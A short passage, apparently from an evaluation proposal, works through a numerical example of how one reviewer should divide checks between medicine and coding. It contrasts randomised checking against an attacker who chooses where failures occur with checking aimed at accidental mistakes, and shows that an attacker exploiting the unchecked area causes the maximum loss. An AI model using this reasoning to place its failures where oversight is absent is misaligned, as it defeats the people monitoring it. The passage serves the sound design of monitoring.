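In this evaluation proposal, the attacker can also represent uncertainty about where failures occur. Suppose one reviewer can check either medicine or coding, and an undetected failure causes a loss of 10 in medicine and 2 in coding. Against an attacker, the reviewer should check medicine five sixths of the time, which limits the average loss to about 1.67 whichever area the attacker chooses. But if failures are ordinary mistakes and nine out of ten occur in coding, always checking coding reduces the average loss to 1. Against an attacker who noticed that nobody was checking medicine, the loss would be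 10 every time. The reviewer therefore has to know whether anyone is choosing where the failures occur.
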